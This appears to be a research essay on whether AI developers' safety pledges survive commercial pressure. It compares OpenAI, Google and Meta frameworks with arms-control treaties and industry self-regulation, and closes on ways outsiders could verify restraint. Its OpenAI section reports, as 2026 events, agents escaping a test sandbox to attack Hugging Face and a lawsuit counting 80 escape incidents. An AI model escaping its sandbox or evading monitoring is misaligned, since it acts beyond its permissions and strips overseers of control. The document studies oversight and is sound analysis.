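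On a generous reading, OpenAI kept its pledge even though this meant delaying parts of Astra's development and taking on an expensive monitoring system. It is unclear how much the pledge influenced these decisions, because the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had already given the company strong reasons to tighten security.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for calling Astra Critical at all. Karnofsky feared that rigid rules would discourage such findings. OpenAI made one anyway, although the pressure against it was weaker than he had in mind, since the finding led only to a partial halt. The label may even have helped advertise how capable Astra was.

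OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. By then the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### The High threshold and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's framework had already applied to less capable models when, in February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a misaligned model might cause harm without any malicious user. OpenAI also warns in the framework that a model able to get past sandboxes, the isolated environments used to test models, could undermine the company's control over every other risk.

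In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It also believes that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had the means to protect the cybersecurity test but didn't use them. Whether it broke the framework depends partly on whether such a test counts as large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't.

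California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging failures that went well beyond a disputed definition. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta counts 80 known incidents and alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping.

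OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its pledge. No court has tested the allegations yet. If Bonta proves them, this will be the clearest broken pledge among the cases considered here.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements for a type of ability if another developer releases a High or Critical model of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

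Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally requires 8, and a rival releases a comparable model with 2. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would let OpenAI drop to 3. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but if criminals can already use the rival's model, OpenAI might reasonably conclude that a second poorly protected model would add little danger. A third company could then reason in the same way, and the industry's safeguards could end up only slightly better than those of its least careful member.

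OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't invoke this exception. But rivals can also influence ordinary approvals. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including what is publicly known about their safeguards. The requirement to publicly acknowledge a change applies only to the formal exception, so outsiders may not learn how much the baseline affected an ordinary approval.

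Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has a similar weakness. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. Google sets an alarm below each of the framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, which a model should trigger before it becomes dangerous.

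In August 2025, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning point for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google had not established whether the model had reached the threshold itself, so it added safeguards as a precaution and released the model. OpenAI's approach to Astra began similarly, with a danger that it could not rule out. Google kept its pledge in this case, but probably because that was easy, since it could add the safeguards and still sell the product.

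### Sixteen companies scored on their White House commitments

The 2023 commitments to the White House allow a wider comparison. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and her colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text. One item is whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. The researchers then looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for an item only if those documents showed that it had done what it promised.

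OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others to produce evidence.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The three items covered cybersecurity, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the remaining five must have averaged about 54%.

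A low score here does not show that a company broke its promise, though sceptics might expect low scores because good security is expensive and customers can't see it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories also build few models of their own. The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, and a company may earn a point because it is good at publishing documents. We can't infer from OpenAI's first place how it would behave when a model became Critical.

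The study also can't show whether companies did anything because of the commitments. A firm that already rewarded outsiders for finding security flaws could score points without changing its behaviour. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed their actions. Without that information, nobody can tell whether keeping a pledge required a company to give anything up.

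Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a stricter standard of accountability, based on work by the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. The White House commitments provided for no monitoring or penalties. Wang and her colleagues could partly make up for the missing information, but they had no power to demand explanations from the companies or punish them.

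### Pledges that companies withdrew

OpenAI dropped one threshold before any of its models reached it. The first version of its framework, published in December 2023, treated persuasion as a dangerous ability. The Critical level, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

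OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It would keep handling the problem through its product rules, including a ban on using its models for political campaigning, and through misuse investigations. Mowshowitz accepts that society must respond too, but finds this a poor reason to stop tracking models' ability to persuade. Product rules can limit what customers do with a model, but they don't commit OpenAI to halt development if the model becomes too persuasive. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI rewrote this part of the pledge before the test.

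**Google's weapons pledge** lasted much longer. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The first reason suggests commitment and the second suggests a lack of means, and outsiders can't tell from the withdrawal alone which mattered more.

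Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. The pledge had lasted more than six years, during which Google turned down at least some military work it could have done, so for a time it probably gave up business to keep the pledge. Google dropped it when demand for military AI was growing and the company no longer thought the restriction wise.

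**Meta's promise of openness** was a promise to release its models, so breaking it could count as restraint. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models, whose weights anyone can download. He also explained that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to AI. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta has since moved to closed flagship models.

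Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta might keep a model closed if its abilities made open release irresponsible, so the move to closed models doesn't clearly break a promise. But Meta made that move while it was spending far more on AI and had more reason to charge for it or keep its methods from rivals. Meta had both safety and financial reasons to close its models, and its earlier openness looks like a pledge it kept while it had little to lose commercially.

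### Telling learning from retreat

Companies defend such changes by saying that a policy should improve as people learn more, which is reasonable. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, before it had models like Astra, and it would be foolish to treat those early guesses as final. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone and extended its monitoring. That looks like learning, because an identifiable event exposed a weakness and the company responded with a stricter, more expensive rule.

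A company can also loosen its rules because it has learned something. If tests show that a feared ability is harmless, the company should stop spending money on safeguards against it. It should then be able to say what it discovered, and to show that the danger is smaller than it thought or that something else now deals with it. Faster progress by rivals may justify a change of policy, but it is not a discovery about the danger. By this standard, Google's new position on weapons was mainly a change of judgement about competition. OpenAI's decision on persuasion is harder to classify because it relied on a new definition of which harms were severe enough to track.

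A company loses less credibility if it changes its pledge years before any model nears a threshold than if it does so when a valuable model is about to cross one. It could reduce suspicion by holding any model already in training to the old rules and applying the new ones only to later models. It could also let outsiders comment on a draft that lists each deleted promise beside its replacement.

The direction of several changes is better evidence than the direction of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that is honestly learning loosens its rules in half of its revisions, and a retreating company does so in 90%. An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance of retreat at 64% after one loosening and 85% after three in a row. This assumes that revisions are independent and equally important, which real ones aren't. A company whose first policy was far too strict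 might honestly loosen it several times.

Some of the difficulty comes from phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", which let a company change what it does without changing the text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a series of shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Such a score would make thresholds easier to compare and make it easier to agree on whether a model had crossed one, but developers could still dispute whether its safeguards were sufficient.

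Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to prioritize whether people can still monitor a model. Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor, so such a rule might soon restrict OpenAI. But Altman and Brockman also want the standards to be shared, so that careful developers don't fall behind. They have not said that OpenAI would stop at the threshold if its rivals refused to.

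## Whether restraint in arms control and industry outlasted new capability

AI companies have been making safety pledges for only a few years. States have been promising for much longer not to build certain weapons or adopt certain policies, and scholars disagree about how much difference those promises made.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

States generally keep the treaties they sign, even though nobody punishes most breaches. By the early 1990s some scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly mattered, and that clearer wording, technical help and more openness would solve most compliance problems. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) answered with a story about a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both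 make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts get larger, each country's gain from cheating rises faster than its gain from the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

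Many arms treaties were shallow by this measure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their long-range missile launchers at roughly the numbers they already had or were building. Their next agreement, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The treaties at the end of the Cold War made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement, which seems to count against the argument. But Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was about to disappear, so the Soviet Union's earlier conduct is a poor guide to how many weapons it would have kept without a treaty.

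A promise about future AI models, such as the White House commitments of 2023, requires more of a company once the company has built a model the promise covers and has customers waiting for that model, even if the wording of the promise has not changed.

### The dispute over currency restrictions

The most detailed statistical argument about whether promises matter concerns foreign exchange. Under Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a member can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. A government short of foreign currency will be tempted to break this promise. Members can't formally withdraw the promise, but the IMF rarely punishes them for breaking it.

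In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied 133 countries over an average of about 20 years each. She estimated that a typical country had an 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year if it had not promised not to, and a 69% chance if it had. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and had almost vanished after six years. She thought governments kept the promise because they feared losing the trust of investors and traders.

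Simmons also found that countries with more competent bureaucracies broke the promise more often. Rationing foreign currency takes skilled officials, so some governments may have kept the promise because they weren't able to break it.

Comparing countries that signed with countries that didn't can be misleading, because each country chose whether to sign. Suppose that 50 countries favour open markets and restrict payments in 20% of years, that 50 others don't and restrict them in 80%, and that signing changes nobody's behaviour. If 40 countries from the first group sign and only 10 from the second, the signatories will restrict payments in 32% of years and the others in 68%. Because of this selection bias, the treaty will seem to have more than halved the restrictions even though it had no effect.

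Simmons had allowed for differences in growth, currency reserves and other economic conditions. Von Stein (*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, 2005) was concerned about differences that can't be measured directly, such as a government's determination to open its economy. She noticed that among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had lifted most of its restrictions.

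Von Stein's statistical model has one equation for whether a country signs Article VIII, and one each for whether signatories and non-signatories restrict payments. It allows unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After allowing for this, von Stein found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, because governments that disliked open markets were unwilling to do what the IMF expected of them before signing.

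Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and still need the promise to hold it back in an unexpected crisis. They also attributed some of the improvement before signing to the treaty, since a careful government would prepare for its obligations. Von Stein had already considered this explanation and doubted it, because countries behaved best in the year they signed and worse afterward.

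Simmons and Hopkins objected to the assumptions in von Stein's model and instead paired new signatories with countries that had not signed but had the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies and trade policies. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they could study. In the year after signing, signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a plausible range of 4 to 43 points.

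Pairing can't remove differences that nobody measured, so it doesn't fully answer von Stein's argument. But her own estimate also shows some effect soon after a country lifts its restrictions, when it might easily reimpose them. The evidence therefore suggests that the promise itself has a modest and probably short-lived effect, in addition to the large effect of which countries chose to make it.

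Selection is a bigger problem with AI companies, because they usually write their own pledges as well as decide whether to make them. There are also too few frontier developers to pair those that signed with similar ones that didn't. A pledge that only screens can still be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that several screening institutions together can inform other states about what a government wants. If a developer signs every pledge except the ones that provide for inspections, outsiders learn something from the pattern.

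### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promise never to acquire them. Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". Most of the countries that joined could not have built a bomb, so we can learn as little about commitment from their compliance as from the restraint of an AI developer with too few chips.

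In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America. States with nuclear-related resources, which had more to give up, were less likely to ratify the treaties. A list of signatories will therefore overrepresent states that lack the means to break their commitment.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study of the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they compared countries that had joined by a given year with countries that were about as likely to join but hadn't. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Of 13 earlier studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found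 mixed results or no clear link.

The new estimate is the best available, but it depends on how well the researchers measured each country's desire for a bomb, which governments hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so a real effect is likely but not proven.

CSIS also describes how the treaty can restrain a government that never wanted it. New leaders with nuclear ambitions can withdraw from their predecessors' promise, but they would have to expel international inspectors, which would alert every country that might try to stop them. This partly answers the type shift problem, because the promise makes a change of aims visible. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years in force, and that no country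 built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty's inspections.

### Promises that ended or were false

**The nuclear test moratorium.** In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. All three had the means to continue. The United States had set off more than 70 devices that year alone. Those tests gave its weapons designers plenty of results to study, so it lost little at first by stopping.

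France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, only a day or two after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing to resume testing while it was still observing the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet series began.

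An observer in the summer of 1961 would have seen that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had gone nearly three years without testing nuclear weapons, though all three were able to. But new tests had become more valuable as designers finished with the old data and thought of new weapons. In 1963 the three governments agreed to a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They kept that promise for good, partly because they could still develop weapons through underground tests.

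**Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty.** In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total. It had been spending nearly a third of its national budget on the navy and could not have won a building race against the United States. By signing, it limited a much richer rival and gave up ships it could hardly afford.

Japan also cheated. Downs and colleagues report that its cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and cite a historian who found that the United States missed most Japanese violations. An Italian cruiser and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded their limits. Their most striking example, the battleship *Yamato*, was not really a violation, because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. By the early 1930s, officers who resented the limits had gained control of the Japanese navy. The government gave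 notice in 1934 and was free of the treaty two years later. Japan had more industry by then and different people in charge, so its withdrawal combined a power shift with a type shift.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then expanded its programme, partly because Soviet scientists expected genetic engineering to produce better weapons. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders strongly suspected the programme existed but did not learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

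These breaches call for different remedies. Better inspection might have exposed the Soviet programme, but it would not have saved the test moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended openly.

### France, China and the test ban

France and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. France had carried out its last nuclear test in January of that year, and China in July. Both had rushed to finish their test programmes before the treaty was ready, and they promised to stop once they had the data they wanted.

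France had shown earlier that a new president could easily reverse an unwritten halt. President Mitterrand suspended testing in 1992, and his successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed it in 1995. But France later signed and ratified the treaty and dismantled its test site in the Pacific. To resume testing, a later president would have to break the law and build a new site. China signed the treaty but did not ratify it, and it kept its test site.

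A promise to give up something the promiser no longer needs is weak evidence of character at the time it is made. It can still be valuable if the promiser uses the quiet period to make a later breach difficult, as France did. An AI company could do the same between training runs, when its staff and investors have least to lose.

### Restraint despite means

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States had been developing them for more than 25 years and had run tests over the Pacific to see how far germs would spread, so it had the means to continue. It destroyed its stockpile and converted the plants that had produced it. The ban has remained in place under every president since, even after genetic engineering made far more dangerous weapons possible.

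Before Nixon gave up biological weapons, his advisers told him that they had little military value for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. They also feared that an American programme would teach poorer countries to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore gave up something it did not much want, and it stood to gain if others did the same. Outsiders also can't be certain where its defensive research ends and weapons development begins. In 2001 journalists revealed secret projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, that some critics thought came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

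Scientists have also held off on experiments they knew how to do. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories seem to have complied until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions the following February. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. Everyone expected this short halt to end, because the promise had to last only until safeguards existed.

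Japan and Germany could build nuclear weapons much sooner than most countries. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and has its own space rockets. Germany has the engineers and industry, though it has closed its nuclear power stations. For about half a century, both countries have accepted inspections and kept their promise not to build a bomb.

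Both also rely on American nuclear protection, so they would gain less from building a bomb than an unprotected country would. Their restraint is conditional on that protection, which has lasted a long time. The European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime* reports that doubts about American protection now fuel nuclear debates in Japan and South Korea, and that many NATO states see talk of a European deterrent as logical. If either country built a bomb after losing American protection, its decades of restraint would still have been real, but they would not have shown an unconditional commitment.

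Having the means to resume can make it easier to stop. Research presented by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that states with latent nuclear ability are more likely to pursue weapons, but also more likely to reverse course, since they could restart easily. An AI developer that pauses but keeps its chips, staff and model weights could also restart easily, so it gives up less by pausing than one that has to dissolve its team.

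### China's small arsenal

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and promised the same day never to use such weapons first. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads. By most outside estimates, China had between 200 and 300 from the 1980s until about 2019. For much of that time, about 20 or fewer of its missiles could reach the mainland United States.

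Many scholars attribute China's small nuclear arsenal to doctrine, arguing that China saw no purpose in trying to match the superpowers. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both thought that a few weapons able to survive an attack would deter any enemy, because no government would accept the loss of even a handful of cities. China also appears to have kept most warheads apart from their missiles, which makes sense for a country that plans only to retaliate.

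Others think China couldn't build more. It was poor, and political upheaval disrupted its weapons laboratories in the 1960s. Its first long-range missiles took hours to fuel, and its first missile submarine worked so badly that it never began regular patrols. A doctrine that called for few weapons suited a country that could build only a few, and its leaders may have come to believe in it for that reason.

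China's stock of plutonium helps separate these explanations. China stopped producing plutonium for weapons around 1990, when outside analysts think it had roughly three tonnes. At 4 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for about 700, more than twice as many as it built, so a shortage of plutonium didn't limit the size of its arsenal. But a warhead is of little use without a missile that can survive an attack, and China had few of those before the 2000s.

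If money had been the main obstacle, China's arsenal should have grown quickly once its economy did, but it stayed small for years after the economy had become one of the world's largest. Lack of means therefore explains the early decades well, but it explains the years from about 2000 to 2019 less well, because China could have built many more weapons then.

China's nuclear arsenal then grew. In 2021, researchers studying satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos under construction in the country's northern deserts. By early 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads, and the American government expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

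China could need a larger arsenal under the same doctrine if an enemy's weapons improved, so a larger arsenal does not prove that its earlier restraint was only a lack of means. Suppose China wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after an enemy has struck first. If half its warheads survive the attack and 80% of those get past missile defences, it needs 20 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 50 warheads. If better American sensors and missiles reduce survival to 10%, and better defences let through only half of the survivors, it needs 20 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 400. These figures are invented, but Chinese strategists have worried about both developments for years.

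A third explanation is that China's aims changed. Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, may want a force that can deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, or may regard a large arsenal as part of being a great power. A force of 1,000 or more warheads would fit this explanation better than the old doctrine, though its size alone can't prove that China's aims changed.

The build-up shows that China's small arsenal depended on circumstances, not that China broke a promise. China still pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, but it never promised to stay below a particular number of them. It said only that it would keep its forces at the minimum level its security required, and it decided for itself what that level was. Many outsiders mistook a long habit for a commitment. They could make the same mistake about an AI company that has always released its models cautiously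 but has never promised to continue.

### Two promises from the chemical industry

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with the Responsible Care programme, whose members promised to follow codes of safe and clean practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates its start to 1989 and links it to the public's poor opinion of the industry. At first the association had no independent checks or explicit penalties.

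In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared pollution by members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with pollution by other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than comparable non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

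Selection into Responsible Care worked in the opposite direction from selection into the IMF's treaty. The IMF generally asked countries to lift their restrictions before joining, so joining was a sign that a country had already done so. A chemical company could join Responsible Care before it had cleaned up, and companies with bad reputations had the most to gain from joining.

Lenox told Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the chemical industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member could have pointed to its falling pollution as proof that it was keeping its promise. Only the comparison with other firms showed that the promise had added little. In the same article, an industry representative replied that the association had since replaced its codes and added a security programme with third-party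 verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists outside verification among the features of more successful programmes, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

**DuPont**, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), made a more specific promise. CFCs were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough.

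DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986, and the next year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In early March 1988 the company's chairman was still telling senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely.

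DuPont kept its word and went further than the law then required. But it had decided for itself when the evidence was sufficient, as AI companies do with their capability thresholds. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The Protocol also limited its rivals, so they could not simply take over its customers. Downs and colleagues note that most cuts in CFC emissions came before countries had ratified the Protocol, which suggests that the original version required little that producers weren't already prepared to do. Governments made the Protocol much stricter in the 1990s, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

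New capability made DuPont's promise about CFCs easier to keep, because better substitutes meant the company would lose less by giving up the chemicals. Better safeguards could do the same for an AI developer if they let it sell a useful model without the dangerous abilities.

### The five questions applied to the cases

The answers below use the five questions that the sceptics' argument suggested for any case of restraint.

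| Case | Could it breach? | Would it gain? | What did it pay? | Who could see? | Who could end the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes | More each year | Little at first | Rivals could detect large tests, but not preparations | Soviet leaders |
| Japan, naval limits, 1922–36 | Yes, but it could not outbuild the United States | Its navy came to think so | Some ships, in return for limits on richer rivals | Rivals missed most violations | The government, with two years' notice |
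| Soviet Union, germ weapons, from 1972 | Yes, and it did | Its leaders thought so | Almost nothing | Almost nobody | There was no restraint to end |
| France, nuclear tests, from 1996 | Yes | Little, since it had its data | Its test site | Seismic stations | The president at first; harder after ratification |
| United States, germ weapons, from 1969 | Yes | Little, given its nuclear weapons | Its stockpile and production plants | Few outsiders | The president at first; later also bound by treaty and law |
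| Japan and Germany, nuclear weapons | Yes, with time | Little while they trust American protection | Some independence in defence | International inspectors | Their governments, by leaving the NPT |
| China, small arsenal, until about 2019 | Increasingly | Disputed | Greater exposure to a first strike | Satellites, in part | Party leaders |
| Responsible Care in its early years | Yes | Yes, by saving on pollution control | Little | The public, through pollution reports | Each company, in practice |
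| DuPont, CFCs, from 1988 | Yes, until the law forbade it | Less as substitutes improved | A small part of its revenue | Regulators and customers | DuPont at first, then governments |

None of these governments or companies held back for decades while clearly believing that it would gain a great deal by abandoning restraint. That favours the sceptics, but the evidence is partly circular, because historians often infer how much a government wanted a weapon from whether it built one. A government that resisted a strong temptation may therefore look as if it had felt none. The cases also show that the gain from abandoning restraint can stay small for a very long time, especially when somebody works to keep it small, as American protection of Japan and Germany has done for generations.

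### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

AI changes much faster than weapons did. China took 17 years to go from its first nuclear test to a missile that could reach the mainland United States, while OpenAI went from its first model with High cyber capability to its first Critical one in about seven months. Governments had years to notice a new weapon, negotiate over it and build instruments to detect it. A halt as long as the test moratorium would now span several generations of AI models, and no developer yet has a record of decades of good conduct.

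States don't sell their nuclear weapons to the public, but an AI company that breaks its commitment by releasing a new model may start earning money from it that day. Simmons argued that governments complied with Article VIII because investors preferred countries that did, whereas an AI company's shareholders may prefer that it release the model.

Companies are also easier to discipline than states. A government can fine a company within its territory or order it to open its laboratories, but nobody could do either to the Soviet Union. A company can also change owners or lose its best engineers to a rival within weeks. This makes a promise that depends on particular people even less secure than it would be in a state, but a law can bind whoever is in charge.

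Outsiders would also find a breach harder to see. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and missile silos show up in satellite photographs. Biological weapons are the closest parallel, since the same laboratory can develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the Soviet Union hid its programme for well over a decade. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers, so outsiders would need some form of inspection to tell.

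## Whether outsiders can check that a developer is holding back

To believe that a developer is holding back, an outsider needs to know that every system the developer has declared obeys the limit and that no undeclared system exists. Iraq's nuclear programme shows why the second condition matters. Until 1991, inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and found little wrong, while Iraq worked towards a bomb in places they didn't visit.

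An AI company can easily have systems that outsiders don't know about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. This broke no promise, but anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by the products on sale would have underestimated it.

### Schedules fixed in advance

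The easiest way to check is to compare a developer's actions with a schedule it has published. If a company announces in June that it will begin training in November, everyone can see in December whether the plan has changed. But rivals can read the schedule too, and a company could announce an unrealistically early date and then present the delay as restraint.

A company can keep its plan secret and still prove later what the plan was. It publishes only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters that changes if even one word of the plan changes. When the company later shows the plan to an evaluator, the evaluator recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. The company would have to publish the hash of exactly one plan per quarter, since otherwise it could publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the most flattering one.

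This method shows whether someone rewrote a plan after the fact, but not whether the plan was realistic or whether training began on the stated day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a rule requiring developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model. Such a rule would produce a dated document each time training starts.

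### Risk reports and their reviewers

In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are safe enough, and an outside reviewer can test that argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

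These reviews show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but a reviewer of a report mostly judges an argument the company wrote. The February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. A report also has a cut-off date, so one published in August can't assess a model that finished training in October.

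From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. In a study published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

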